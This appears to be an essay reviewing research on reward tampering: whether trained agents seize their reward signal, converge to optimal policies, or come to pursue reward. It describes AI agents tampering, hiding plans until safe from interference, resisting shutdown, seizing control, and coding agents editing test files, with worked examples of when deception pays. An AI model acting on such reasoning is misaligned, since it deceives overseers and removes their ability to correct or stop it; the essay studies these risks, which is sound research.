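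Michael Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, worries less about agents tampering with their reward functions and more about them tampering with the inputs. He argues that an agent given its reward function doesn't need to learn a model of it, and that an agent with no model of how its reward function could change won't try to change it. He expects such an agent to gain power and arrange to receive whatever observations its function scores highest. Cohen thinks Hibbard's remedy doesn't work in general because it requires the designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues allow for a learned model, so the practical disagreement is over whether anyone can write a reward function that reads such a model reliably.

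### Six assumptions about an agent that learns

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn from experience what produces its reward. Suppose the cleaning agent has always received an accurate reward. Everything it has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward measures the tidiness of the house and the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number the sensor sends. These hypotheses make different predictions only when the number doesn't match the tidiness. An agent that cares about future reward may find it worth testing which hypothesis is right. If the second is, the best plan is to control the number.

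The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in his essay. Two concern what the agent learns:

- **Assumption 1:** The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment. Cohen's example is an agent that treats depression. It could hardly outperform human therapists if it were worse at working out what was causing a patient's illness.
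- **Assumption 3:** The agent isn't heavily biased against the hypothesis that its reward is the physical signal. Cohen accepts that a program which has only ever seen chess boards may well have such a bias. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell that stores the result. He expects the bias to be small in agents that do economically useful work, because they need a model of the real world anyway.

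Two more concern planning:

- **Assumption 2:** The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- **Assumption 4:** A test that separates the hypotheses is possible, and it costs little whichever one is true.

To see how these fit together, suppose that the cleaning agent earns 1 per step by tidying, and that a test costs it one step of tidying but settles the question. If reward is just the sensor's number, it can earn 10 per step from then on. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to this hypothesis. Testing is worthwhile if

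γ × (1 + 9p)/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ), or p > (1 − γ)/(9γ).

The threshold probability is 11% with a discount factor of 0.5, just over 1.2% at 0.9, and about 0.11% at 0.99. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore investigate a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely. One way to make Assumption 4 doubtful, according to Cohen, is to give the agent a short planning horizon. Another is to stop it from learning once it is in use, so that an experiment can't teach it anything, but he expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

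The last two assumptions concern the agent's ability to get its way:

- **Assumption 5:** If people can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that some achievement is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably bring it about. Cohen thinks this could fail if designers shut the agent and its operator in a sealed room for the length of each task.
- **Assumption 6:** A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal opponent in a game that it is possible to win. The opponents here are people who want to keep control of the reward.

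Only the second assumption comes close to requiring optimality. Cohen says that a pessimistic agent, or one that quantilises, may avoid it. The first and sixth require an agent at least as good as people, which could still be far from optimal. Cohen also warns that a suboptimal policy may seek power by mistake, even when its designers have removed the incentive, though he expects such mistakes to become rarer as agents improve.

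The first assumption is more controversial than it looks. It implies that the agent will try to work out where its reward comes from, but critics deny that training on reward generally produces agents that pursue it. The essay also puts the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. That estimate depends on Cohen's personal probabilities for the six assumptions and for matters such as future laws and surveillance, so it is much more speculative than the argument about hypotheses.

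### Keeping a tampered reward

If an agent gives itself the highest possible reward, people may notice and stop it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that tampering therefore leads to self-preservation and deception. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is a grown grizzly. A computer program that seizes its reward also needs electricity, spare parts and people not to interfere, so the optimal policy includes securing all of these for as long as reward counts toward its objective.

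Suppose that an agent earns 1 per step for its work and 10 per step once it has tampered, with a discount factor of 0.99. Honest work forever is worth 100. If the agent tampers openly, people have a 5% chance at each step of noticing and switching it off, after which it earns nothing. Its expected return is

10/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 168.

If nobody could ever stop the agent, the return would be 1,000. Tampering is therefore better than honest work even when people will probably catch the agent soon, but preventing them from interfering is worth far more than the tampering itself.

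With the same numbers, deception can be the better policy. If the agent can expect to be safe from interference after n more steps, it can work honestly until then and tamper afterwards, for a return of 100 + 900 × 0.99ⁿ. This is better than tampering now if n is at most 256. Until it tampers, the agent behaves just like an honest one, so a supervisor who watches only its work cannot tell the two apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would wait at most 4 steps, so the argument for patient deception depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans.

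A weaker agent might have no chance of becoming safe from interference. Suppose it could try to take control immediately but would be switched off if it failed. The attempt would be better than open tampering only if its chance of success exceeded about 17%. Below that, the optimal policy in this example is to tamper openly, which would at least give people a warning.

An agent can also do well without minimizing the risk of being stopped. If people have a 0.1% chance per step of stopping the tampering, the agent's return is about 910, or 91% of the maximum. Only an agent close to the optimum would have a strong reason to remove the remaining risk. To tamper at all, however, an agent only needs to be able to find an opportunity and recognize that tampering would increase its reward. To hide its plans, it needs the foresight to compare reward now with reward later. A competent agent could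 do either and still fall well short of the best possible return.

Bengio and colleagues claim that tampering is the "uniquely *correct*" way for an agent to generalise from its training, even if it never had the chance to tamper during training. This is plausible as a claim about optimal policies when the reward system is within reach, the discount factor is high and tampering allows a much larger reward than any honest policy can earn. But we can't use the training record to tell an agent that would generalise this way from one that learned to value the task or one that merely has habits. And if nobody computes a reward once the agent is in use, no action can increase its return, so any tampering then would have to come from an aim it acquired in training. Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained agent keeps acting to maximise the reward it anticipates, even if that reward never comes,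 and their claim doesn't hold for agents that don't do this.

### Evidence from language models

The best-known experiment on reward tampering in language models is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which trained models on a curriculum of tasks with exploitable flaws. Early tasks allowed simple exploits, such as agreeing with a user's politics, and later tasks allowed more elaborate ones, such as altering a rubric. The experiment then tested the models in an environment where they could rewrite their own reward function. A small proportion of the time they did so, without having been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, gives the rate as less than 1% in environments held out from training. Retraining the models not to exploit the earlier tasks did not eliminate the tampering,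 nor did training them to be harmless.

The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about convergence. If rewriting the reward function earned the highest reward available, an optimal policy would have done it almost every time. These models were far from that policy and left the function alone in more than 99% of trials. But they did occasionally tamper, so an agent doesn't have to be near the optimum to do it. A low rate is also only limited reassurance when a developer runs a model millions of times. At a rate of one in a thousand, for example, a million runs would include about a thousand cases of tampering.

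The result's implications for ordinary training are less clear, because the researchers deliberately rewarded their models for exploiting a series of flawed tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that such conditions may not arise naturally. It counts this experiment and a 2025 study of specification gaming in reasoning models, by Bondarenko and colleagues, as a consistent but weak positive signal. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) likewise says the tampering occurred "under constructed conditions". Bengio and colleagues use the experiment to support their argument, but they call its findings "weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios". None of the models had to protect its reward from people for long, so the experiment doesn't test whether tampering leads to taking control.

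Coding tests provide evidence from models that had not gone through such a curriculum. A coding agent's score usually comes from a file of tests, and changing that file is close to reward function tampering, although a benchmark score is not the reward that trained the model. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave programming problems to three companies' coding agents and recorded how they cheated. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more likely than the others to submit heuristic solutions, which don't change the tests. All the models cheated much more on ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some answers that could reasonably be considered correct.

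*EvilGenie* also found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less over time, and that in general, models that solved more of the problems cheated less. A model that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from altering the tests, so its restraint on that problem is weak evidence of what it would do on one it can't solve. The paper therefore doesn't rule out that cheating has only moved to harder tasks.

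## Does real training reach the optimum?

Whether an optimal policy would tamper with its reward matters in practice only if training produces that policy or one close to it. Researchers have proved that some learning algorithms converge to the optimum, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration. A real agent may be unable to explore that thoroughly, and in a dangerous environment the attempt could destroy it.

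### Trying every action in every state

In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)]

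Here max picks the highest entry in the new state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Watkins and Dayan gave the first full proof in 1992 that the table converges to the true optimal values. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give a simpler proof for any finite environment. It requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition. Their sum grows without limit, so updates can correct any bad first guess, but their squares add up to only about 1.64, so the effect of chance eventually averages out.

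The proof compares the table with an imaginary environment built from the agent's records. Taking an action in this environment replays one of the earlier times the agent took it, and taking an action the agent has never tried ends the run with no further reward. The table always contains exactly the optimal values for this imaginary environment, which comes to match the real one as the agent gains experience. So if a Q-learning agent has never gone to the faulty sensor, its table contains the optimal values for a house where going there ends the run with no further reward.

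The theorem doesn't specify how the agent should explore. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, which *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) defines as taking the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. Suppose that the cleaning agent has already learned to tidy and that ε is 10%. It has four actions, so it takes any particular one other than tidying with probability 0.1/4, or 0.025. Suppose also that it carries everything it tidies to a box at its starting point, so each time it tidies it ends up back there. To reach the sensor, it must take the five right steps in a row by chance:

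0.025⁵ ≈ 0.00000001

That is about 1 in 100 million attempts. At one attempt per second, the average wait is more than three years.

One visit isn't enough either, because Q-learning passes value back one step at a time. The entry for the last step rises only after the agent has learned what the spot is worth and arrived a second time. Even with a large step size, the entry for the fourth step then rises only after the agent gets within one step of the sensor by chance (1 in 2.6 million attempts). Next it must get within two steps (1 in 64,000), and so on. Designers often reduce ε during training, which can make the trip practically impossible. If ε is 1/t at step t, the agent's chance of ever making the trip is at most about 1 in 100,000, even in an infinite run.

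These odds depend heavily on the house. If the agent tidies on the spot instead of returning to the box, its random moves accumulate. Five random moves then take 67 steps on average, and they have a 1 in 3⁵, or 1 in 243, chance of being the right five. If the designers return the agent to the start after every five moves, it will reach the sensor about once every 16,000 steps. The reward and ε are the same as before, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone whether training will find a flaw.

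### Following the gradient

Policy gradient methods, which many developers use to train language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that the most common form converges to the global optimum. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, and that training runs have some chance of starting in any state. It also assumes exact gradients, meaning that the algorithm knows how each adjustment would change the expected return without estimating it from samples.

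The cleaning agent shows why the starting states matter. Tidying is a local optimum. With the rewards used so far, a first step towards the sensor has a higher expected reward than tidying only if the agent's chance of taking each of the other four steps is above about 42%. Below that, even an exact gradient pushes the agent back towards tidying. But if some runs start one step from the sensor, the agent learns to take that step, because it earns 90 and tidying earns 10. Heading for the sensor then becomes the better choice from two steps away, and the agent goes on to learn the same behaviour from progressively farther away.

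Reaching the optimum can take a very long time. For one version of the method, Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of updates needed. Suppose the house has 1,000 states, runs start equally often in each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the best return from the usual starting point is 5.9. The upper limit for getting within 1 point of that return is about 80 million billion updates, though training may need far fewer.

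Some problems really are this slow, however. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with at most three actions per state in which the standard method needs at least

(c/η) × S^(2^(c′/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here S is the number of states, η is the step size, and c and c′ are constants. The agent has exact gradients and starts equally often in every state. The delay comes from a chain of states in which the agent can't learn what to do in one state until it has learned what to do in others. The time for each state is roughly at least the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes a million updates, the state two places further on takes a billion, and two places beyond that the figure is about 30 trillion.

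Relying on this slowness for safety would be a mistake. A variant called natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to get within ε of the best return, where ε is now the permitted shortfall. With γ = 0.99 and a shortfall of 1 point out of a possible 100, that is at most 20,000 updates, however many states there are. Li and colleagues point out that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, builds on this variant.

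The guarantee of fast convergence also assumes exact gradients, but a real agent has to estimate them from experience. An agent that never visits a rewarding state gets a gradient of zero, however poor its policy is. Even a policy with some chance of reaching every state can have almost no gradient. Agarwal and colleagues describe a corridor with a reward only at the far end. If the corridor has about 600 states and the agent steps forward less than a quarter of the time in each, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy is at least 75 points below the optimum. No practical number of samples would be enough to estimate the gradient's direction.

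Real agents also use neural networks instead of a separate number for every action in every state, and a given network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the final shortfall for one simple family of restricted policies. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of updates grows, but the rest depends on how well the policy's features can fit the values of actions, and more training doesn't reduce it.

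### When exploring everything is fatal

In many environments, some actions prevent an agent from exploring further. For example, a cleaning robot that falls down a stairwell can't explore the rest of the house. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) notes that ε-greedy exploration visits every action in every state infinitely often only if no group of states can trap the agent forever.

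Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this is unavoidable for a very general learner. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected return approaches the best return available from its current situation. This requirement is weak, since even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it when no policy could do better from there.

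Their proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it stops trying some plan after 20 attempts. Its experience so far is consistent with a world in which the 21st attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so the agent must do well there too, which requires trying the plan again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so as long as the opportunity keeps arising, the agent tries every plan infinitely often, including any that might destroy it.

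If each attempt at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least p, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If p is one in a thousand, the agent has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts. It can avoid this only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world always has some way to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

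An agent that isn't guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy can behave more sensibly than one that is. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, or else gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the second action will give 0 forever. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, this probability rises to about 99%. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying again is then worth at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action. An agent that weighs the probabilities correctly therefore never tries again, even though it may miss the higher reward.

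Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot for a flying task. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. The designers give up the guarantee of reaching the optimum to make exploration as safe as the mentor.

### Turner's objection and Christiano's reply

In 2022, Turner argued that the convergence theorems are irrelevant to real agents. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. An algorithm that meets the theorems' conditions eventually passes this value back to wherever the agent is, and the agent sets off to get the drug. People don't have to become addicts in this way, and Turner argued that a real AI wouldn't either, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. Turner concluded that a real AI wouldn't explore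 tampering with its reward, and that the theorems therefore don't apply "even in spirit".

This argument is persuasive for an agent that learns in the real world, but too strong for one that learns in simulation. An agent that crashes a simulated car can start again, and its developer can run millions of episodes and choose where they begin. The theorem about fatal exploration doesn't apply here because it concerns an environment that never restarts. If the cleaning agent trained in a simulated house and some episodes began in the hall, it would soon find the sensor.

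Turner later added that the limit of infinite training is often ill-defined. Infinite data could contain different situations in any proportions, and the result might depend on whether the amount of data or the training time goes to infinity first. Neither can reach infinity in practice. An agent that can reach its own training process might also set its learning rate to zero, which would violate the theorems' assumptions. These questions have straightforward answers for a fixed set of simulated tasks that the agent can't interfere with, but they may have none for an agent that keeps learning while it works in the world.

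Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human preferences, replied to Turner's original argument. He agreed that gradient descent, the method of improving a network by small adjustments, generally misses the optimal policy. But he argued that one policy earning more reward than another is a strong reason to expect training to favour it, even if training never finds the best policy. In his view, an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He also doubted that exploration was the obstacle, because the reward differs from task completion even during ordinary good behaviour unless designers take extraordinary care over it.

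The two have different flaws in mind. The cleaning agent's reward has one large flaw in a place it rarely visits, so whether training finds it depends on exploration. Suppose instead that the sensor gives 1.05 for clearing a floor and 1 for clearing a shelf, though the owner values both equally. The agent then encounters the flaw during its normal work, and training will shift it towards floors. Human ratings probably produce many flaws of this second kind, since an agent can nearly always score slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Christiano's argument is convincing for such rewards. It gives less reason to expect that training will find a flaw the agent rarely encounters, and it doesn't settle whether an agent that exploits a flaw values reward for its own sake.

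Turner answered with a case in which the agent itself prevents the discovery. Past training has given an agent a reward of 1 for each raspberry it gets. It now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent understands its training well enough to foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and get fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze. A policy gradient method learns only from what the agent does, so the expected update towards blueberries is zero, however large the reward.

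Another participant objected that it would be odd for an agent to predict how a reward would change it but not be drawn to the reward. They argued that a planner that can foresee the update can also foresee the 100 points, so it would take the blueberry. They were willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take it, but nobody in the discussion reported testing this. A third participant replied that planners often judge plans by learned values, which may not match the reward. The objector answered that EfficientZero corrects its values whenever its model predicts a higher reward.

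The objection holds for algorithms like EfficientZero, which are designed to predict reward and use those predictions to choose plans. It is weaker for agents trained by policy gradients, whose planning, if they do any, could serve whatever aim they have picked up. Even so, Turner's agent needs control over its own exploration. If the developer's software replaces 10% of its actions with random ones, as in ε-greedy training, the agent will enter the maze if the maze is close enough, even if it has decided to stay out. Language models usually explore by sampling from their own probabilities, so a model that never proposes a plan gets no feedback on it.

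### What a pretrained model tries first

In the calculation, the cleaning agent knew nothing about sensors and could reach one only by luck. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on an enormous amount of text that includes descriptions of faulty sensors and of people who cheat on tests. If a language model controlled the cleaning robot, it might come up with the plan to park in front of the sensor and try it immediately, before training had rewarded anything.

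Suppose it tries the plan in one attempt in a thousand. Many developers use a policy gradient algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, about 160 groups will contain the plan. For the agent that takes random steps, the expected number is 0.0016, so the plan would almost certainly never succeed during training.

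*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in an artificial world where agents had to switch to a new action after their own failures, the outcome depended largely on the expected number of training groups containing a success by the new action. When this number was too low, training only strengthened the agents' old habits. Above a threshold, the agents discovered the new action and used it more generally. Near the threshold, the result depended on luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The experiments used one family of algorithms, and the researchers couldn't test the threshold on a 7-billion-parameter language model because the model didn't yet play whole games reliably.

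Turner conceded part of this point in a note added to his essay in 2025. He had originally asked why an agent early in its training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In the note, he wrote that he hadn't understood that pretraining would make such thoughts possible so early, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He still thought experiments should settle the question.

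What happens after the first discovery depends on how common each strategy is. The AI safety group Geodesic explored this with toy models in July 2026. In one of them, a policy can fail a task, complete it faithfully, or hack the reward. Faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the agent can complete only 80% of the tasks, while the hack always earns 1. At each update, the weight on a strategy changes in proportion to

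(probability of the strategy) × (its reward − average reward).

A common strategy can grow faster than a rare one that has a higher reward. The policy learned to hack when the faithful and hacking strategies started out equally likely. When hacking started out much rarer, the policy first became faithful, then turned to hacking after enough further training. In this model, following the exact gradient always leads to the highest reward eventually.

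The same formula can be used to calculate how much a lower initial probability of hacking delays the hack. Let h be the probability of the hack. Once failures are rare, the logarithm of the odds, h/(1 − h), grows at a rate proportional to 2 × 0.2 × h(1 − h), where 0.2 is the difference in reward. While h is small, the time until hacking becomes as common as honest work is roughly proportional to 1/h. Reducing the initial probability from 1% to 0.1% makes this time about nine times longer. Pretraining can shorten the delay by raising the probability of a plan from one in 100 million attempts to one in a thousand.

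Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so the result depends partly on luck. In Geodesic's small-batch simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with different strategies, depending on what the policy happened to try first. Some starting points that were safe under the exact gradient led to hacking after the same amount of training when a run sampled the hack early. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition and doesn't claim that language models behave the same way.

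There is some evidence that it does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same kind of equation to predict how a real language model's behaviours change during reinforcement learning. The equation combines how common each behaviour was before training with how much extra reward it earned, using a single learning constant set from one run. Across 318 runs, this predicted the changes more accurately than the starting model's behaviour alone. The starting model was informative about safety-relevant behaviours, but some of them became much more or less common during training.

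The number of problems a model can already solve is not enough to predict the result of reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared two versions of a model that, before reinforcement learning, were almost equally likely to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. After the same kind of training, one averaged 51.9 on a set of benchmarks and the other 59.2. The higher-scoring version had first been trained with guidance from a teacher model, which changed how it spread probability over possible continuations.

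### Near-optimal on the training tasks

Real training sometimes gets close to the optimum in a narrower sense, which is that the model's average reward is near the maximum possible. Developers can often check this without any theorem, because the maximum is known. Suppose that each coding task gives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. No policy can average more than 1, so a model that averages 0.99 is at most 0.01 below the optimum on those tasks. The medical model described earlier came fairly close, with more than 94% of the possible reward on its training questions.

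Such a model may still be far from optimal elsewhere. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an extreme case in a language model that mixed two policies, called Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on Bob's set of questions raised the model's accuracy on that set but reduced it to 0% on Alice's, although the underlying questions in the two sets were identical. A separate test showed that the model now chose Bob almost every time. The paper concludes that training changed which policy the model selected and did not remove its ability to answer. The researchers built the model to have this split, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training causes one.

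Geodesic's last toy model shows how such a difference can stay hidden. A policy begins as a mixture of three patterns of reasoning: one that usually fails, one that does the task for good reasons, and one that behaves identically in training but badly in new situations. The last two earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. Runs that began with different mixtures had identical reward curves and got equally close to the optimum on the training tasks. In new situations, only the run that began with more of the good pattern still did the task reliably.

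## Does training on reward produce an agent that pursues reward?

An agent that pursues reward can exploit a flaw in its reward function that went undiscovered in training, once it learns that the flaw exists. The difficulty of discovering rare flaws through training would therefore give little protection once the agent is in use, because the agent would keep moving towards the reward-optimal policy without further training. An agent that had learned some other aim, or only habits, would not exploit the flaw.

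In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that pursue reward. His reason lies in how training works. After each attempt, a policy gradient method changes the agent's network by roughly

step size × (reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely).

Reward appears in the update formula only as a multiplier. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and the formula gives it no information that high reward is good. The update strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded actions. If an agent gets reward for picking up trash, training reinforces its routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. As Turner puts it, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Training would reinforce a desire for reward only if thoughts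 of reward had helped to produce the rewarded actions.

Turner has since separated three claims in this argument: that reward is not an agent's goal by definition, that a reward function does not usually express how good outcomes are, and that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Experiments could refute only the third claim. It applies to policy gradient methods, not to planners such as the Go program AlphaZero, which are designed to optimise predicted reward.

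Turner does not expect training to produce what he calls a reward optimizer, an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If training rewarded such an agent for eating pizza, it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. The cleaning agent would show this preference if it chose a dirty house with a sensor that reads "spotless" over a clean house with the sensor unplugged. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without any explicit concept of reward.

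Human evolution is a familiar analogy. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it has produced people who want food, sex, status and company, and who use contraception. Those wants led to descendants in the environment where they evolved, and they persisted when the environment changed.

The analogy to evolution shows that selection by some criterion can produce minds that don't pursue that criterion. It is weaker evidence about what usually happens, particularly in language models. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, as Turner has conceded.

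### A network that tracks reward

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects that a training method that never plans for reward can still produce an agent that does. His example is a bandit, a machine with two arms, one of which gives more reward than the other. A simple network with no inputs learns by a basic policy gradient method to pull the left arm. When the arms swap rewards after training stops, the network keeps pulling the left arm because that is all it learned to do.

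Gwern's other network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next, and it receives its past rewards as input. The same method trains it through many swaps. When the arms swap again, it pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly switches to the other without any change to its weights.

Under plausible payouts, a statistician would wait for about five failures in a row before switching arms. Suppose the good arm pays 1 on 80% of pulls and the bad arm on 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the arms have swapped. If the odds start at 500 to 1 against a swap, four failures in a row reduce them to about 2 to 1 against, and a fifth makes them about 2 to 1 in favour. A network that switches then collects about 76 in the first 100 pulls after the swap, while the simple network collects about 20.

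Knowing that a developer used a policy gradient method doesn't rule out an agent that tracks reward. The result depends on whether the network has memory, whether it can observe its rewards or something that predicts them, and whether training varied enough to make tracking them worthwhile. If the left arm had always given the most reward, the recurrent network would only have needed to learn to pull left. Gwern also uses the evolution analogy to support the opposite conclusion, since evolution can't plan but produced people who want to win at Go.

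The example doesn't show that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A bandit has no task apart from getting the reward, so the network never faces the choice in his definition. Gwern notes that a short rule could replace the network: stay with the last arm if enough recent pulls gave a reward, and otherwise switch. Few people would say that such a rule wants anything. But whether the network is a reward optimizer hardly matters for the question of convergence, since the rule and the network both move to the better arm when the rewards change.

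### Motives that training cannot tell apart

A rival approach is to ask which motives training would favour if they arose. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat training as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will bring about some result. They intend the model to predict behaviour and do not claim that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

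One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent that wants to write correct code fails those tests, so it earns slightly less reward than one that wants to pass every test and score highly on the reward model. Whenever the reward is flawed, training therefore favours some other motive over the one the developer intended.

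As in Geodesic's toy models, a rarer motive that earns more can still win if training goes on long enough.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three broad families of motive that could earn the maximum. *Fitness-seekers* pursue their own selection, or something that directly causes it, such as reward. *Schemers* have a long-term goal that they can serve only if training keeps them, so they seek high reward for that purpose. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives and habits which between them cover everything in training. The cleaning agent could have any of these motives and tidy all day while the hall door was shut. They come apart when it learns about the sensor:

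| What the agent pursues | What it does on learning about the sensor |
|---|---|
| Tidying, triggered by the sight of mess | Keeps tidying |
| Reward in the current run | Parks at the sensor |
| Staying in use | Keeps tidying for as long as the owner might replace it |
| A long-term goal of its own | Keeps tidying until it has a better way to reach the goal |

Only the agent that wants reward in the current run moves straight to the optimum. The last two may eventually stray further from what the owner wants, but on the day the door opens they look exactly like the first.

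Selection doesn't distinguish between motives that lead to the same reward, so the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. Pretraining makes some motives more likely to be present at the start. A single motive that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a list of special cases, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits are quicker to execute than reasoning about reward, which favours kludges. Some people expect schemers because there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, though Turner's objections to counting arguments apply here too. On the other hand, a schemer that only seeks reward during training might lose its unused further reasons for seeking it and come to want reward for its own sake.

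They also expect real training to stop well short of the best possible behaviour, so a motive that earns less than the maximum reward can survive. They compare the result of training to a draw from a probability distribution that combines the priors with the effect of selection. On this view, the intended motive could survive, but so could unintended ones.

The paper acknowledges gaps in its model. Early penalties for one exploit could stop an agent from ever trying a subtler version, in which case the order of events would matter more than the final ranking by reward. The model also leaves out the possibility that a capable AI might change its aims by reflecting on them.

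Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward itself has no special status among these aims. Most language models receive one reward at the end of an episode, so an agent that cares about the whole episode behaves in training just like one that cares only about the return from its current action. The two agents might behave very differently in deployment. An agent that cares only about its current action would struggle to seize control of anything in a single step, but one that treats a months-long deployment as one episode would have time to try.

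An agent that wants influence after training differs from both, because it will give up reward to avoid replacement. Developers could offer an AI real control of its training process inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Redwood Research calls this an honest test. An agent that wants reward now should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, but an agent that wants influence should decline. The AI may not believe the offer, in which case its refusal reveals little.

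It is unclear what a reward-seeker does when nobody is computing a reward. Redwood Research suggests that it may act on the chance that it is still in training, however small it thinks that chance is. Training could favour this disposition, since an agent that stopped pursuing reward whenever it believed it was deployed would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But this pressure is weak if nothing in training looks convincingly like deployment. An agent without this disposition would act on its other motives instead, and those could be better or worse.

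### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Wanting reward is a general strategy, and general strategies should do best when an agent faces many different tasks. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this intuition into a toy model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two types, depending on whether the agent reasons about how to get reward. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, S the chance of success with it and D the chance of success without it. The expected reward on one task is

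pS + (1 − p)D.

Training changes all three quantities, and each skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it. If every learning rate is 1 and training follows the gradient, the log-odds of p and D change at these rates:

log-odds of p: p(1 − p)(S − D)

log-odds of D: (1 − p) × D(1 − D)

In the first line, reasoning about reward spreads while it gives an advantage, but slowly if it starts out rare. In the second, the agent meanwhile gets better at doing the task directly, which reduces that advantage. S improves in the same way as D, at a rate proportional to p. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because S starts higher or because S improves fast enough to overtake D.

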